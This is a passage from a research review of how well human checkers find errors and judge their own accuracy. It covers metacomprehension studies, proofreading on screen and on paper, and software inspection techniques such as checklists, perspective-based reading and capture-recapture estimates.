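|---|---|---|
| One paragraph, conflicting claim worded as already established | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph, conflicting claim worded as new | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs, conflicting claim worded as already established | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs, conflicting claim worded as new | 62% | 51% |

Students missed more contradictions in the longer texts and were more confident when they did. They gave a high rating after 35 of their 46 misses in three-paragraph texts, compared with 10 of 20 in single paragraphs. The effect of wording is surprising if readers tend to overlook what a sentence takes for granted, but the "new" versions also gave a reason for the conflicting claim, which may have made it seem sensible.

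Overall, students who gave a high rating had found the contradiction 68% of the time, compared with 54% for those who gave a low rating. A high rating was therefore only slight evidence that a student had found the contradiction. The rating is also an imperfect measure of confidence in the search, since someone who has just found a contradiction could reasonably say that the text was hard to understand.

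Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume they understand a text until they run into a problem, such as an unfamiliar technical term. A missed error gives no such signal, so a page can seem clean to a checker who has missed every error on it.

### Metacomprehension accuracy and overconfidence

In most later research, people read several texts, judge how well they understood each one and then take a test on each. Metacomprehension accuracy is normally the correlation between a person's judgments and test scores across the texts, which measures how well they know which texts they understood better. Overconfidence is the gap between a person's average judgment and average score. In this invented example, two readers get the same scores but judge themselves very differently.

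| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readers' test scores | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Maya's judgments | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 80 |
| Tom's judgments | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Maya is overconfident by 25 points, but her correlation is 1, so if she has time to reread only one text, she will choose the one she understood least. Tom isn't overconfident, but his correlation is 0, so his judgments can't help him choose which text to reread.

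Most readers are closer to Tom than to Maya in this respect. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, put the average correlation at 0.24. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension*, put it at 0.18 for people who had no help with their judgments. Many of these studies use a correlation called gamma, which compares texts two at a time. Gamma is the share of pairs, leaving out ties, that a reader ranks correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. A gamma of 0.24 means the reader gets 62% of pairs right, when guessing would give 50%.

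The tests may explain part of this poor result. If each text has only a few questions, luck affects the scores, so even a perfect judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1.

For someone checking a report, the equivalent of metacomprehension accuracy would be knowing which sections still contain errors. The meta-analyses measured comprehension, so they don't show how well checkers can do this. If checkers are no better at it than readers are at judging their own comprehension, those who reread only the sections they feel least sure about will leave many errors in the others.

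### Cues behind the feeling of understanding

The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes growing evidence that feelings of understanding are often inferences, though people may think they show directly how much they know. Readers infer how well they have understood from cues, so their judgments are only as good as the cues they use.

Some of these cues, such as familiarity with the subject and interest in it, exist before reading begins, so they can't reflect what happened during it. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields. The students' confidence matched their results well when the two fields were compared. Within a field, however, those with more expertise judged their understanding less accurately. Both results make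 sense if students relied on how well they knew the subject. A physics student can correctly expect to understand physics texts better than music texts, but that doesn't help them tell which of two physics texts they understood better.

Researchers cited this result for almost 20 years as evidence that experts judge their understanding less accurately than novices. *Expertise and the Illusion of Comprehension* (Jee, Wiley and Griffin, 2006) re-examined that claim, so it is safer to conclude only that expertise doesn't guarantee good self-assessment. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, a meta-analysis with 2,406 participants, similarly found that better learners were slightly worse at predicting which items they would remember, partly because they remembered more of the items they had expected to forget.

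As they read, people can use how easy the text feels as a cue to how well they understand it. They tend to think they have learned less when a task feels effortful, though *The Relation Between Student's Effort and Monitoring Judgments During Learning* (2020) found that this depends on the type of task. Effort can be misleading, because working hard at a difficult passage may be how a reader comes to understand it.

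Readers also judge their understanding by how much of the text they can recall. Most people mentioned this when researchers asked how they had made that judgment. But someone can recall many details without seeing how they fit together, and wrong details may come to mind as readily as right ones.

These cues seem likely to be even less reliable for checking, although this is an inference from studies of comprehension. A false sentence can be as easy to read as a true one, and a familiar subject can make a wrong name look right. The only errors checkers can recall are the ones they found, which come to mind easily.

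### Asking checkers how many errors they have found

A few researchers have compared people's estimates of how well they proofread with how well they actually did. In *Metacognition and proofreading*, Hargis, Yue and colleagues (2016) asked 31 students and 31 older adults (average age 78) to proofread two passages of about 236 words. Each passage had 16 planted errors: misspellings of short and long words, words that sound like the right one ("piece" for "peace"), and mistakes in verb tense or agreement. Participants had three minutes for each passage. They estimated what percentage of the errors they would find, circled the errors they noticed, then estimated what percentage they had found.

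On average, participants expected to find 65% of the errors and afterwards thought they had found 66%, but they had found 53%. They were no better at judging their second passage than their first. Nobody had told them how they had done on the first, so they had little reason to revise their estimates.

The average participant circled between eight and nine of the 16 errors and missed seven or eight. Someone who believed they had found 66% of the errors would conclude that there were 13 in total and that only four or five remained.

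Individual readers were further off than the average gap of about 12 percentage points suggests. Hargis and colleagues report an average calibration error of about 21 points, presumably larger because it ignores whether each person guessed too high or too low. The two age groups were about equally accurate in judging themselves. People who were more interested in the passage or more motivated to do well did not judge their performance more accurately, although the more motivated older adults did find more errors.

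Participants found 71% of the misspelled short words but only 38% of the errors in tense or agreement. A single estimate for the whole passage can't show whether they knew about this difference. Someone who is rightly confident of catching misspellings might be too confident of catching other errors.

Professional software developers judged their own checking more accurately. In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999) asked 30 developers at Bosch Telecom to look for defects in one of three pieces of code, each 375 to 666 lines long. The code's author or another experienced developer had planted typical defects. The developers used a checklist of 27 questions, then estimated what percentage of the defects they had found.

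If a developer finds 15 defects and thinks that this is 75% of them, the estimate implies a total of 20. El Emam and colleagues compared these implied totals with the 8 to 11 defects known to be in each piece of code. The median error was zero, and the middle half of the errors ranged from 25% too low to 21% too high. On the same measure, the averages for Hargis's proofreaders imply a total about 19% too low. That is within the range for the middle half of the developers' errors, but the developers as a group didn't tend to be overconfident.

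The checklist, the developers' professional experience or the inspection training they had just received might explain the difference. However, developers with more experience didn't give significantly better estimates than those with less.

The result is also less reassuring than a median error of zero suggests. If a developer finds six of ten defects and estimates a total of eight, the estimate is only 20% too low, but the developer thinks two defects remain when there are four. The true totals are uncertain too. The code came from working software, and the researchers added any genuine, unplanted defects that participants reported to the list, but it left out any that everyone missed. If there were any, the developers had found a smaller share than the researchers calculated and were more overconfident than the figures suggest.

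El Emam and colleagues also cite a 1985 experiment by Selby, in which people's estimates correlated at 0.57 with the share of faults they had found. Among those who read the code instead of testing it, the correlation was 0.79. This suggests that people who found a larger share knew they had done better. They could still have been overconfident, because the correlation would be the same if everyone had added 20 points to their estimate.

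In another experiment, people who inspected a spreadsheet alone caught 63% of the errors and were overconfident. So checkers' estimates can be informative, but they are often too high. This evidence comes from checking fairly small amounts of material for errors in spelling, grammar, program code and spreadsheets. The case that readers are overconfident about finding false statements, or contradictions between distant passages, in a long report still rests mainly on research into comprehension and the illusion of knowing.

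A checker's feeling of having finished is weak evidence that few errors remain. An explicit estimate is more useful, because someone else can compare it with a required standard. El Emam and colleagues found that using developers' estimates to decide whether code needed a second inspection was rarely worse than never inspecting again, and much better when the standard was strict. But never inspecting again is a weak baseline, and the researchers didn't compare the estimates with statistical methods based on how much the errors found by different readers overlap.

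### What improves the judgments

Readers judge their understanding more accurately if they write a summary of each text, or list its key words, after a delay. The delay typically comes from reading all the texts before summarising any of them. Immediately after reading, people can still remember much of the wording, so they can easily write a summary even of a text they haven't understood well. Later they have to rely more on their understanding, so they can judge it partly by how hard the summary is to write. The delay alone doesn't help, and neither does just thinking about the text.

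Explaining a text to oneself while reading is a less reliable method. Readers must work out how each statement fits with the rest, which should reveal gaps in their understanding. The method improved readers' judgments in some experiments but made them slightly worse in another, perhaps because reading and explaining at the same time demanded too much.

Readers also judge their understanding more accurately when they know what the test will involve. Many assume that understanding a text means remembering its details, so they judge themselves by how much they remember. Their judgments predict their results better if researchers tell them that the questions will require inferences and show them examples. In one experiment this worked even when readers learned about the test only after they had finished reading.

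Across 26 comparisons of such methods, including rereading and drawing diagrams, the average correlation was 0.14 without them and 0.41 with them. In terms of gamma, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 57% to about 70%. Preparing readers for the right kind of test tended to have the largest effect, although the differences between methods weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yang and colleagues found that combining methods tended to increase the benefit.

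A checker could summarize each section of a report some time after reading it, to find the sections that need another look. But a good summary doesn't show that a section's figures are right, so the method is better suited to finding gaps in understanding than to estimating missed errors. Self-explanation might help more, because a checker who tries to explain how two statements fit together could notice that they conflict. This report has no evidence on either method from people estimating how many errors they missed.

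The lesson about matching judgments to the test is easier to apply. An editor could ask the checker to estimate separately what share of the misspellings, false statements and contradictions they found, instead of asking whether the report is ready. The checker would then have to consider whether they had compared the figures on different pages, and couldn't base the whole answer on how clean the spelling looked.

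Hargis and colleagues suggest that people might need direct feedback, or more than two attempts, to learn how well they proofread. An employer could give checkers feedback by planting errors in practice documents and showing them which ones they missed. If a checker repeatedly estimates finding 65% of the planted errors but finds 53%, the employer can lower that person's later estimates for real documents, provided those contain similar kinds of error.

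## Checking on screen and on paper

Guides to proofreading often recommend printing a document before checking it. Many proofreaders also believe that they catch more errors on paper, but they seldom learn what they missed, so they can't easily tell whether this is true. Studies of comprehension seem to support this belief, but *Print versus digital* points out that most of these studies don't involve finding or correcting errors.

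Kong and colleagues' meta-analysis of 17 studies found that, on average, people understand a text slightly better on paper than on a screen, but take about as long to read it on either. Bachmann, who describes the meta-analysis in the yearbook of Estonia's Supreme Court, adds that paper's advantage is clearest when time is short. According to Leiden Psychology Blog's *Screen vs paper*, the medium affects comprehension of expository texts, such as manuals and news articles, but not of casual reading.

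Paper should therefore help most when someone is checking a long report under a deadline. But if screens are worse because readers understand less on them, paper should help mainly with errors of meaning.

### Proofreading on early screens

In a companion to the review by Mouthaan and Vitello, Vitello (2022) reviewed 26 experiments that compared proofreading on screen and on paper. Of the 25 that measured accuracy, 15 found no significant difference, five found that people did better on paper, and five had mixed results. No experiment found that people detected errors significantly better on a screen than on well-printed paper.

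Before 2000, 13 of 19 experiments found that people read significantly more slowly on at least one kind of screen than on paper. None of the five later experiments that measured speed found a significant slowdown.

In one of the earliest experiments, from 1984, Gould and Grischkowsky had 24 clerk-typists look for misspellings during six one-hour work periods. The screen showed green letters on a dark background, and the texts had about one misspelling every 150 words. The typists read about 159 words a minute on screen and 205 on paper, but they missed similar shares of the misspellings (33% and 30%). Over the day, their miss rate stayed near 30% on paper and varied between about 30% and 35% on screen. Like Ahr's thesis, this is evidence against the idea that people get much worse at finding typing errors as they work.

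In a 1987 experiment by Wilkinson and Robinshaw, proofreading accuracy fell more on screen than on paper. The 24 participants proofread for 50 minutes on each medium, looking for misspellings and for mistakes in spacing and capitalisation. On paper, they missed about 22% of the errors in the first ten minutes and 25% in the last ten. On screen, misses rose from about 25% to 38%. Participants also read more lines on screen towards the end, so they may have been hurrying as well as tiring.

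Gould and colleagues at IBM then ran two series of experiments, both published in 1987, to find out why people read more slowly on screens. In one experiment, nine people proofread from a printed page, from a screen and from a photograph of the screen, which reproduced its coarse green letters on paper. In another, 18 people used good and bad printouts, two older screens with green letters, and a better screen with dark letters on a light background and anti-aliasing, which smooths the jagged edges of letters.

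| Participants | Material | Words a minute | Misspellings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Printed page | 222 | 85% |
| 9 | Photograph of the screen | 176 | 82% |
| 9 | Screen | 165 | 69% |
| 18 | Good printout | 236 | 69% |
| 18 | Better screen | 218 | 72% |
| 18 | Older screens | 189 and 207 | 64% and 63% |
| 18 | Bad printout | 175 | 42% |

The photograph slowed readers down almost as much as the screen did, so most of the slowdown came from how the letters looked. Reading speed on the better screen didn't differ significantly from reading speed on good paper. Gould and colleagues tentatively credited this to dark letters on a light background, higher resolution and anti-aliasing.

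Image quality explains accuracy less well. People found nearly as many misspellings in the photograph as on the printed page, but significantly fewer on the screen. With only nine participants, this difference could be due to chance, especially since most of the team's experiments found no significant difference in accuracy. However, those experiments weren't well suited to detecting one, because many of the texts had only six to nine misspellings. In one experiment, a gap of 12 percentage points (77% on paper, 65% on a screen without anti-aliasing) was not significant.

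In 1998, Ziefle still found that students proofread worse on screens similar to IBM's better ones than on paper. They detected 78% of misspellings on paper, 73% on a high-resolution screen and 70% on a low-resolution one. They also read about 10% more slowly on the screens.

### Proofreading on modern screens

Flat screens later removed the flicker of older displays and made sharper text normal. Three teams have since tested proofreading with different kinds of error. Wharton-Michael (2008) used two newspaper articles, one about smoking and one about the music industry. Shibata and colleagues (2015) also used newspaper articles but planted only errors of meaning. Köpper, Mayr and Buchner (2016) used short stories with spelling and grammar errors.

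| Study | Screen | Length of each text | Errors in each text | Result on paper | Result on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wharton-Michael | Computer with Microsoft Word | About 550 words | 17 in spelling, grammar, punctuation, formatting and repeated words | 57% found | 46% found |
| Shibata and colleagues | iPad | One page | 5 in meaning | About 60% found | About 50% found |
| Köpper and colleagues, experiment 1 | 15.4-inch laptop | About 870 words | 16 in spelling, 14 in grammar | Score of about 12 | Score of about 12 |
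| Köpper and colleagues, experiment 4 | iPad 2 | About 540 words | 12 in spelling, 8 in grammar | Score of about 8 | Score of about 8 |

Köpper's scores are the number of errors found minus false alarms. They look low partly because people had too little time to finish each text. In the first experiment, people read only about 500 words of each story in the three minutes allowed, a stretch that would contain about 17 errors.

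These are the strongest experiments on surface errors. Each had more than 60 people per group, while most others in Vitello's review had about 20. Each person's score also came from only one medium. Köpper (2015) explains in *Lesen am Bildschirm*, a German dissertation on the same experiments, that people who try both media may work harder on the one that seems more difficult, which could hide a real difference.

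Participants read for 21 minutes in the first experiment and 63 minutes in the second, where detection and speed still didn't differ between screen and paper. People reported more eyestrain after using the laptop, though, and dimming the screen in the third experiment didn't help. In the fourth, a tablet lay at the same shallow angle as the paper. The difference in eyestrain disappeared, and people read about 8% faster on the tablet without finding fewer errors.

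Sharper screens may make proofreading more comfortable without improving detection. In a later experiment, Köpper found no difference in proofreading between displays with 132 and 264 pixels per inch, but people using the coarser one reported more headaches and muscle pain. Of the participants in the first experiment who tried both media, about 80% preferred paper and 7% the screen.

Wharton-Michael's result seems to contradict Köpper's, but it may have more to do with marking errors than with seeing them. Participants corrected the paper version by hand and the screen version with Word's track changes. Some may have noticed errors on screen but found them awkward to correct. The difference also depended on the article. In the article about smoking, people found 10.5 errors on paper and 7.3 on screen. In the one about the music industry, they found 9.0 on paper and 8.3 on screen, and the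 difference was not significant.

Shibata's experiment is the most relevant to checking what a report claims, because all its planted errors were errors of meaning. Its result is consistent with the research on comprehension. But it had only 24 participants, and with five errors in each article, the difference between 60% and 50% is half an error per article. Some participants also had trouble with the tablet's touchscreen.

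Eden and Eshet-Alkalai (2013), in *The effect of format on performance*, found no such difference. They asked 93 students to find errors in 600-word papers and improve the writing. The students did about equally well on screen and on paper in every category of error, and finished faster on screen. So the evidence is fairly good that a modern screen doesn't make spelling and grammar errors harder to find, but the evidence on errors of meaning is thin and inconsistent.

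### Why a screen might still make errors harder to find

If poor image quality no longer explains a disadvantage on screen, the way people read there might. Years of skimming web pages may have taught people to read everything on a screen quickly and shallowly. The results for speed don't support the simplest version of this idea, that people do worse on screen because they read faster. Eden's students and Köpper's tablet readers were faster on screen and did no worse. Shibata's participants did do worse on screen, but they weren't reading any faster.

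People could still read less deeply on a screen, even at the same speed. Researchers could test this by repeating Schotter's experiment on screen and on paper. If readers pay less attention to meaning on a screen, unpredictable words should slow them down less there than on paper.

Any tendency to skim may also depend on how much the reader has at stake. *Making sense of mode effects*, a UK government page about on-screen exams, cites a review in which only 10 of 78 studies used results from real exams. Professional checkers may be more motivated than the volunteers in most experiments.

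Readers may also judge their own performance less accurately on a screen. Some studies have found that they overestimate their comprehension more on screen than on paper. In a follow-up to their proofreading experiment, Hargis and colleagues found that people caught fewer errors on screen but estimated their accuracy to be about the same on both. A checker who overestimates their accuracy could stop too soon. That wouldn't explain the extra misses in the original experiment, though, because it had a three-minute limit. Vitello also notes that the researchers gave few details about the screen version.

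Shibata's participants also pointed at the text and slid a finger or pen along it more often on paper than on screen, and those who did this more found more errors. The researchers suggest that pointing helps people keep their attention on a passage and compare it with a distant one, and that sliding a finger along the line stops them from skipping words. But they didn't assign people to touch the text or leave it alone, so careful readers may simply point more and also find more errors. Researchers could easily test this by telling half the participants to follow each line with a pen.

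### Scrolling through long documents

Readers of a printed report can remember that a figure was near the top of a left-hand page, and can lay page 3 beside page 40. A screen usually shows only one part of the text at a time, and scrolling changes where each passage appears. *Screen vs. paper* (2015), based on a conference session about e-books, argues that people will keep returning to paper for some purposes until reading software provides better spatial landmarks.

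If readers do lose their place more easily on screen, reading there should make contradictions between distant passages harder to notice, more so than other errors. But a reader who already suspects a contradiction can search the document much faster on screen than on paper.

The experiments in Vitello's review can't settle this. Some of their texts ran to several pages, but the planted errors were mostly misspellings and other slips that readers could recognise immediately. Shibata tested errors of meaning only in one-page articles. Gould and colleagues found that whether a page showed 22 or 28 lines made no difference to detection, but that is a small change compared with scrolling through a fifty-page report.

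Chan and colleagues (2014) provide some evidence on scrolling itself. Thirty-nine students proofread 18 Chinese passages on screen, with two, four or eight lines visible at once and 26, 36 or 46 characters per line. According to Mouthaan and Vitello's review, more scrolling went with faster proofreading but poorer error detection.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with another result in the same summary. Longer lines also went with faster and poorer proofreading, even though they fit more text into the window and so should reduce scrolling. The effect of line length on detection wasn't significant, however. This experiment is too weak a basis for concluding that scrolling causes people to miss errors, let alone for estimating how many more errors someone would miss when checking a long AI-generated report in a browser.

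### Spacing, text size and the amount of text visible

In Chan's experiment, people found more errors with one-and-a-half line spacing than with single spacing, and double spacing was not significantly different from one-and-a-half. Chan and colleagues suggest that neighbouring characters interfere with each other when lines are close together. Mouthaan and Vitello found no other study of line spacing and proofreading, so the result may not hold for alphabetic writing.

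They conclude that larger text helps people read and proofread, but only up to a point. They relied heavily on studies of reading speed and comprehension because few experiments on layout measured error detection. The reading studies often disagree. Recommended line lengths on screen, for example, range from about 55 to 100 characters.

Hiding part of the text might help people concentrate on the rest. In a 2001 experiment by Porte, 60 Spanish students who were struggling in an English writing class proofread short texts on screen. A frame showed four lines at a time and masked the rest. The students found the most errors with 45-character lines and the fewest with 75-character lines. Porte concluded that people detect more errors when less text is visible.

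The frame held at most 180 characters with 45-character lines, compared with 300 with 75-character lines. But the lines were also shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of line length from that of the amount of text. Lines of 35 characters were no better than lines of 45, which suggests that showing less text stops helping at some point. Fluent readers might benefit less than students working in a foreign language.

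Teachers have recommended a simpler version of the same method, covering the page with a ruler or a sheet of paper and checking one line at a time. The evidence for it is anecdotal. It is probably better suited to finding misspellings than contradictions, because it hides the earlier passage the reader needs for comparison.

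## Reading speed, checklists and assigned perspectives in formal inspection

A ruler slows readers down, but it doesn't tell them what to look for or stop two people from overlooking the same error. Formal inspection, a procedure software engineers use to check programs and their specifications, has rules for all of this. Many specifications are long documents in English prose that can be false, contradictory or incomplete, so they resemble ordinary reports more than most laboratory material does.

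### Fagan's procedure

Fagan's 1976 paper from IBM, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, describes an inspection team of about four people. A moderator, ideally from another project, runs the inspection. The other members are the program's designer, its coder and a tester.

Each member first studies the material alone, with a list of the errors that recent inspections found most often and a checklist of clues to them. At the meeting, one member, usually the coder, explains the design in their own words, covering every piece of logic at least once. When somebody spots an error, the moderator notes its type and severity, and the team moves on without discussing a solution. Afterwards the moderator makes sure that every error has been corrected. If the corrections affect more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

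Some of these rules could prevent misses that are common in ordinary reading. To restate a passage, the coder has to work out what it says, which makes good-enough processing less likely. To record an error, the coder has to make a decision about a particular place in the text, as Marsh and Fazio's readers did when they pressed a key.

Inspection sessions last no more than two hours because, according to Fagan, most teams find fewer errors after that and recover once they have done something else. He gives no figures for this decline. The typists in Gould and Grischkowsky's experiment found about the same share of misspellings in each of six one-hour periods, but they didn't have to follow a program's logic.

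Fagan reports that a team at the insurance company Aetna inspected the design and code of a program with 4,439 statements. The inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements and later tests found another eight per thousand, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. About half of the errors they caught were errors of logic, mostly missing steps, which suggests that inspection can reveal omissions. But 82% is probably too high, because the total leaves out any error that also escaped the tests and six months of use.

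In another comparison, inspected code had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in a walk-through, a looser group review led by its programmer. Walk-throughs also lacked trained moderators, fixed roles and checklists, so the comparison can't show which part of the procedure helped.

### Whether slower reading finds more errors

For complex systems programs, Fagan suggests planning for 125 lines of code an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting, or 24 seconds a line. He didn't test different speeds, and simply comparing his examples would mislead. The Aetna team worked four to six times as fast as systems programmers, yet it caught 82% of the known errors, compared with about two-thirds in one systems project. Aetna's program was probably easier to follow, so people could read it faster and still miss a smaller share of the errors.

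When reviewers check similar material, the bias may make slow reading look more effective than it is. Careful reviewers may read more slowly and also find more errors, even if the extra time doesn't help them. Recording errors also takes time, so someone who writes down ten will seem to have read more slowly than someone who writes down two, even if they read at the same speed.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, tried to isolate the effect of review speed by controlling statistically for other influences in two sets of data, on 371 and 246 programs. The data came from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers review their own work. Such controls can account only for recorded differences between developers or programs, so a remaining link between speed and detection could still come from something unrecorded, such as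 how carefully a developer was working that day. The developers also knew their programs, unlike someone who checks a stranger's report. In data from courses in the same method, developers caught 53% of their design errors when they reviewed the design, according to *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016).

Experiments that control reading speed give better evidence of cause and effect. Van Jaarsveld's results with the Moses questions suggest that hurrying causes some misses. But a reader can also accept a wrong name after spending plenty of time on it, so a speed limit mainly helps with misses caused by haste. There is also no sound way to convert 150 lines of code into pages of prose.

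### Unguided reading and checklists

In unguided reading, which software researchers call ad hoc reading, reviewers look for anything wrong in whatever way they like. A checklist adds questions for them to answer. With Fagan's lists, for example, reviewers check whether the design defines all constants and whether each branch of the program leads to the right place. He argues that people have to learn how to find errors and should concentrate on the most common and most expensive kinds.

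A checklist should be most useful for omissions, because nothing on the page prompts the reader to think of them. A checker of the council's notice who was asked "Does the notice name every school with too much lead?" would have to look for the two names. But if a checklist concentrates on frequent errors, reviewers may pay less attention to rare ones, which people already tend to overlook. Reviewers can also tick a question such as "Are the figures consistent?" without comparing any figures.

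The evidence for checklists is weak. In a 1995 experiment by Porter, Votta and Basili, reviewers with a checklist did no better than those without guidance. Data from 308 inspections by industrial engineers over three years also showed no significant improvement from checklists. The average engineer in those inspections found about 53% of the faults, but some found ten times as many per hour as others. A modest benefit from checklists would be hard to detect among such large differences.

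### Scenarios and perspectives

Porter and Votta argue in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* that unguided reading and checklists both force all reviewers to rely on unsystematic methods. Scenario-based reading instead gives each reviewer a narrower task and a procedure for doing it. The 1995 experiment used specifications in a formal notation for control systems. One scenario covered the consistency of data types, another safety properties, and a third ambiguous or missing information.

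Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, report that people who used these scenarios did about 35% better than those who read with a checklist or without guidance. They were also no worse at finding defects outside their own scenario. That is reassuring, since Schotter's proofreaders paid no extra attention to meaning when they were looking for nonwords. But Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the comparison in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* and got partly different results.

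Perspective-based reading divides the work by role. Basili and colleagues had each reader act as a tester, a designer or a user of the planned system, and produce something that a person in that role would need. Designers sketched a design and users wrote a manual. Testers wrote a test for every requirement and answered five questions as they did so. One was whether they had all the information they needed, which can reveal an omission. Another was whether some other requirement would call for a similar test but give a contradictory result. To answer that, testers have to search for a conflicting passage, whereas an ordinary reader notices a distant contradiction only if they happen to remember the earlier statement.

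Assigning readers a perspective could also work for other documents. Someone reading the council's notice as the technician in charge of the June tests has to know whether to visit twelve schools or ten, and someone reading it as a parent will want to know which two schools had too much lead. Neither role helps much in finding misspellings such as "labratory".

#### The NASA experiment

Basili and colleagues tested their method on volunteer software developers from a NASA laboratory, 12 in a pilot study in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. The developers read four specifications with planted defects. Two were general documents, one for a cash machine (17 pages, 29 defects) and one for a car park (16 pages, 27 defects). The other two came from NASA's own field and had 15 defects each. On the first day, the developers read one NASA document and one general document in their usual way, which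 relied on a set of typical concerns built up over time. On the second day, they each learned one perspective and used it to read the other two documents.

The researchers also estimated what teams would find by combining the lists of three people who had worked alone. For the new method, each simulated team had one reader from each perspective.

| Documents | One reader, usual method | One reader, one perspective | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, three perspectives |
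|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 1994 | 21% | 25% | 44% | 53% |
| NASA, 1994 | 14% | 13% | 30% | 31% |
| General, 1995 | 25% | 32% | 48% | 62% |
| NASA, 1995 | 47% | 51% | 79% | 85% |

For single readers, only the difference on the general documents in 1995 was statistically significant. For teams, both 1995 differences were significant. Even with an assigned perspective, a reader working alone missed about two-thirds of the defects in a general document of 16 or 17 pages.

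Detection in the NASA documents rose far more between the pilot and the 1995 run than with the change of reading method. In the pilot, developers worked at their own desks, with interruptions, on 27-page documents that they considered too long for one session. For the 1995 run, the researchers shortened those documents, added practice beforehand and held the sessions in a classroom. The participants were also different, so the gain can't be credited to the shorter documents alone. Still, it suggests that the conditions of a check may matter more than the reading method.

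The order of the methods and documents makes the comparison between methods harder to interpret. Everyone used the new method on the second day, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The general documents also came after the NASA ones on the first day and before them on the second. If people tire during a day, this order favoured the new method on the general documents and worked against it on the NASA ones.

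The developers seem to have tired. The Shape of Code's blog post *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015) reanalysed the original data and found that developers detected a higher percentage of defects in the first document of each day. It found no noticeable effect of the reading method on detection.

There could still have been an effect that wasn't noticeable. Suppose the second day, with its new method, added a fixed number of percentage points to a single reader's score, and being first in the day added a different fixed number. On the general documents in 1995, the two effects added up to 7.5 points. On the NASA documents, the effect of the second day minus the effect of being first was 4 points. The second day and new method therefore added about 5.8 points, and being first added about 1.8. In the pilot, the same calculation gives about two points for each.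 These estimates are rough because scores varied greatly from person to person, and they can't separate the effect of the new method from that of practice.

Some developers may not have followed the new method at all. Less experienced developers seemed to keep to it more closely, while more experienced ones tended to fall back on their old habits. An organisation that assigns perspectives would therefore have to check that people use them, which it can easily do by asking for the tests or the manual.

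#### Pooled results

Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the available experiments on teams. On requirements documents, perspective-based reading was more effective than unguided reading but less effective than checklists, so he found no clear overall benefit. He also found strong signs of researcher bias. Many researchers had thought the case for scenarios was already strong. *An internally replicated quasi-experimental comparison of checklist and perspective-based reading* describes it as a major finding that such methods help teams find more defects than unguided reading or checklists do.

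His result implies that checklists work better than unguided reading, which Porter, Votta and Basili did not find. Differences in the type of document and the quality of the checklist might explain the conflict. A checklist of specific actions, such as comparing every total with the table it comes from, may be more like a good scenario than like a list of vague reminders. On present evidence, some guidance is probably better than none for a complicated document, but there is no good reason to prefer assigned perspectives to a well-made checklist.

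### What a second reader adds

Suppose two readers each have a chance *p* of catching any given error, independently of each other. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.53, as it was for the industrial engineers, two readers find 78% of the errors. A third reader raises this to 90%.

Real readers tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder than others. If the chance of catching an error varies from one error to another, with average *p* and variance *V*, and the two readers are equally able, the share that both miss is

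(1 − *p*)² + *V*

In the earlier example of 50 misspellings and 50 contradictions, *p* averages 0.5 and *V* is 0.16. Two readers therefore miss 41% of the errors, compared with 25% if every error were equally hard to find.

The NASA results show a milder form of this problem. If readers missed errors independently, teams of three would have found about 57% of the errors in the general documents in 1995 with the usual method and 69% with perspectives, based on the average scores of single readers. The simulated teams found 48% and 62%. Teams fell three to nine percentage points short of the prediction in all eight combinations of method, year and type of document.

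The shortfall was always smaller with perspectives, so different roles may have made readers' misses overlap less. But reduced overlap explains little of the teams' improvement. On the general documents in 1995, perspectives raised team scores by 14 points, about 12 of which would be expected from the readers' better individual scores. The roles also left gaps. In 1995 the six people who used perspectives on the cash-machine document all missed the same six of its 29 defects.

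How much a second reader helps should depend on why the first one missed something. If the first reader's mind wandered on page 12, the second reader's probably wandered somewhere else, and the pair will do nearly as well as the simple formula predicts. They will do worse if the error is a wrong name that sounds right to both, or a contradiction that neither would think to check for. Having the two read in opposite orders could keep their late lapses from falling on the same pages, although it made no difference in breast screening. Giving the readers different instructions, or choosing readers with different expertise, would work better for errors that both find hard.

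Readers may not need to meet to get most of this benefit. Fagan thought that people found most errors in the meeting, but he asked them to prepare mainly so that they would understand the design. Basili and colleagues cite experiments in which reviewers first searched for defects alone, and meetings then had little effect on the number found. Reviewers noticed a few new defects in the meeting but failed to report others that they had found on their own. An article in Communications of the ACM also describes several studies that conclude meetings are unnecessary, or probably so. Bruce Hungerford's literature survey found that meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks.

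Cost is the main objection to formal inspection. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) found universal agreement that inspections are effective but uncertainty about whether they are worth the money. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* (Rigby, German and colleagues, 2014) reports that few companies use them because developers and organisations complain about the time they take. An editor with a limited budget could have two people read the text separately and combine their lists of errors.

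### Estimating what two readers missed

Two separate lists also let a team estimate how many errors remain. Fagan's estimate relies on past performance. If a team usually finds half of all errors and has just found ten, about ten remain. Capture-recapture estimation instead uses the overlap between the two lists, with the same formula as Pólya's method for proofreaders. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain.

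With such small numbers, the estimate changes a lot if the reviewers have one more or one fewer error in common. If Anna and Ben had both found only five of the same errors, the estimate would be 24, with seven still to find. If they had both found seven, it would be about 17, with two still to find.

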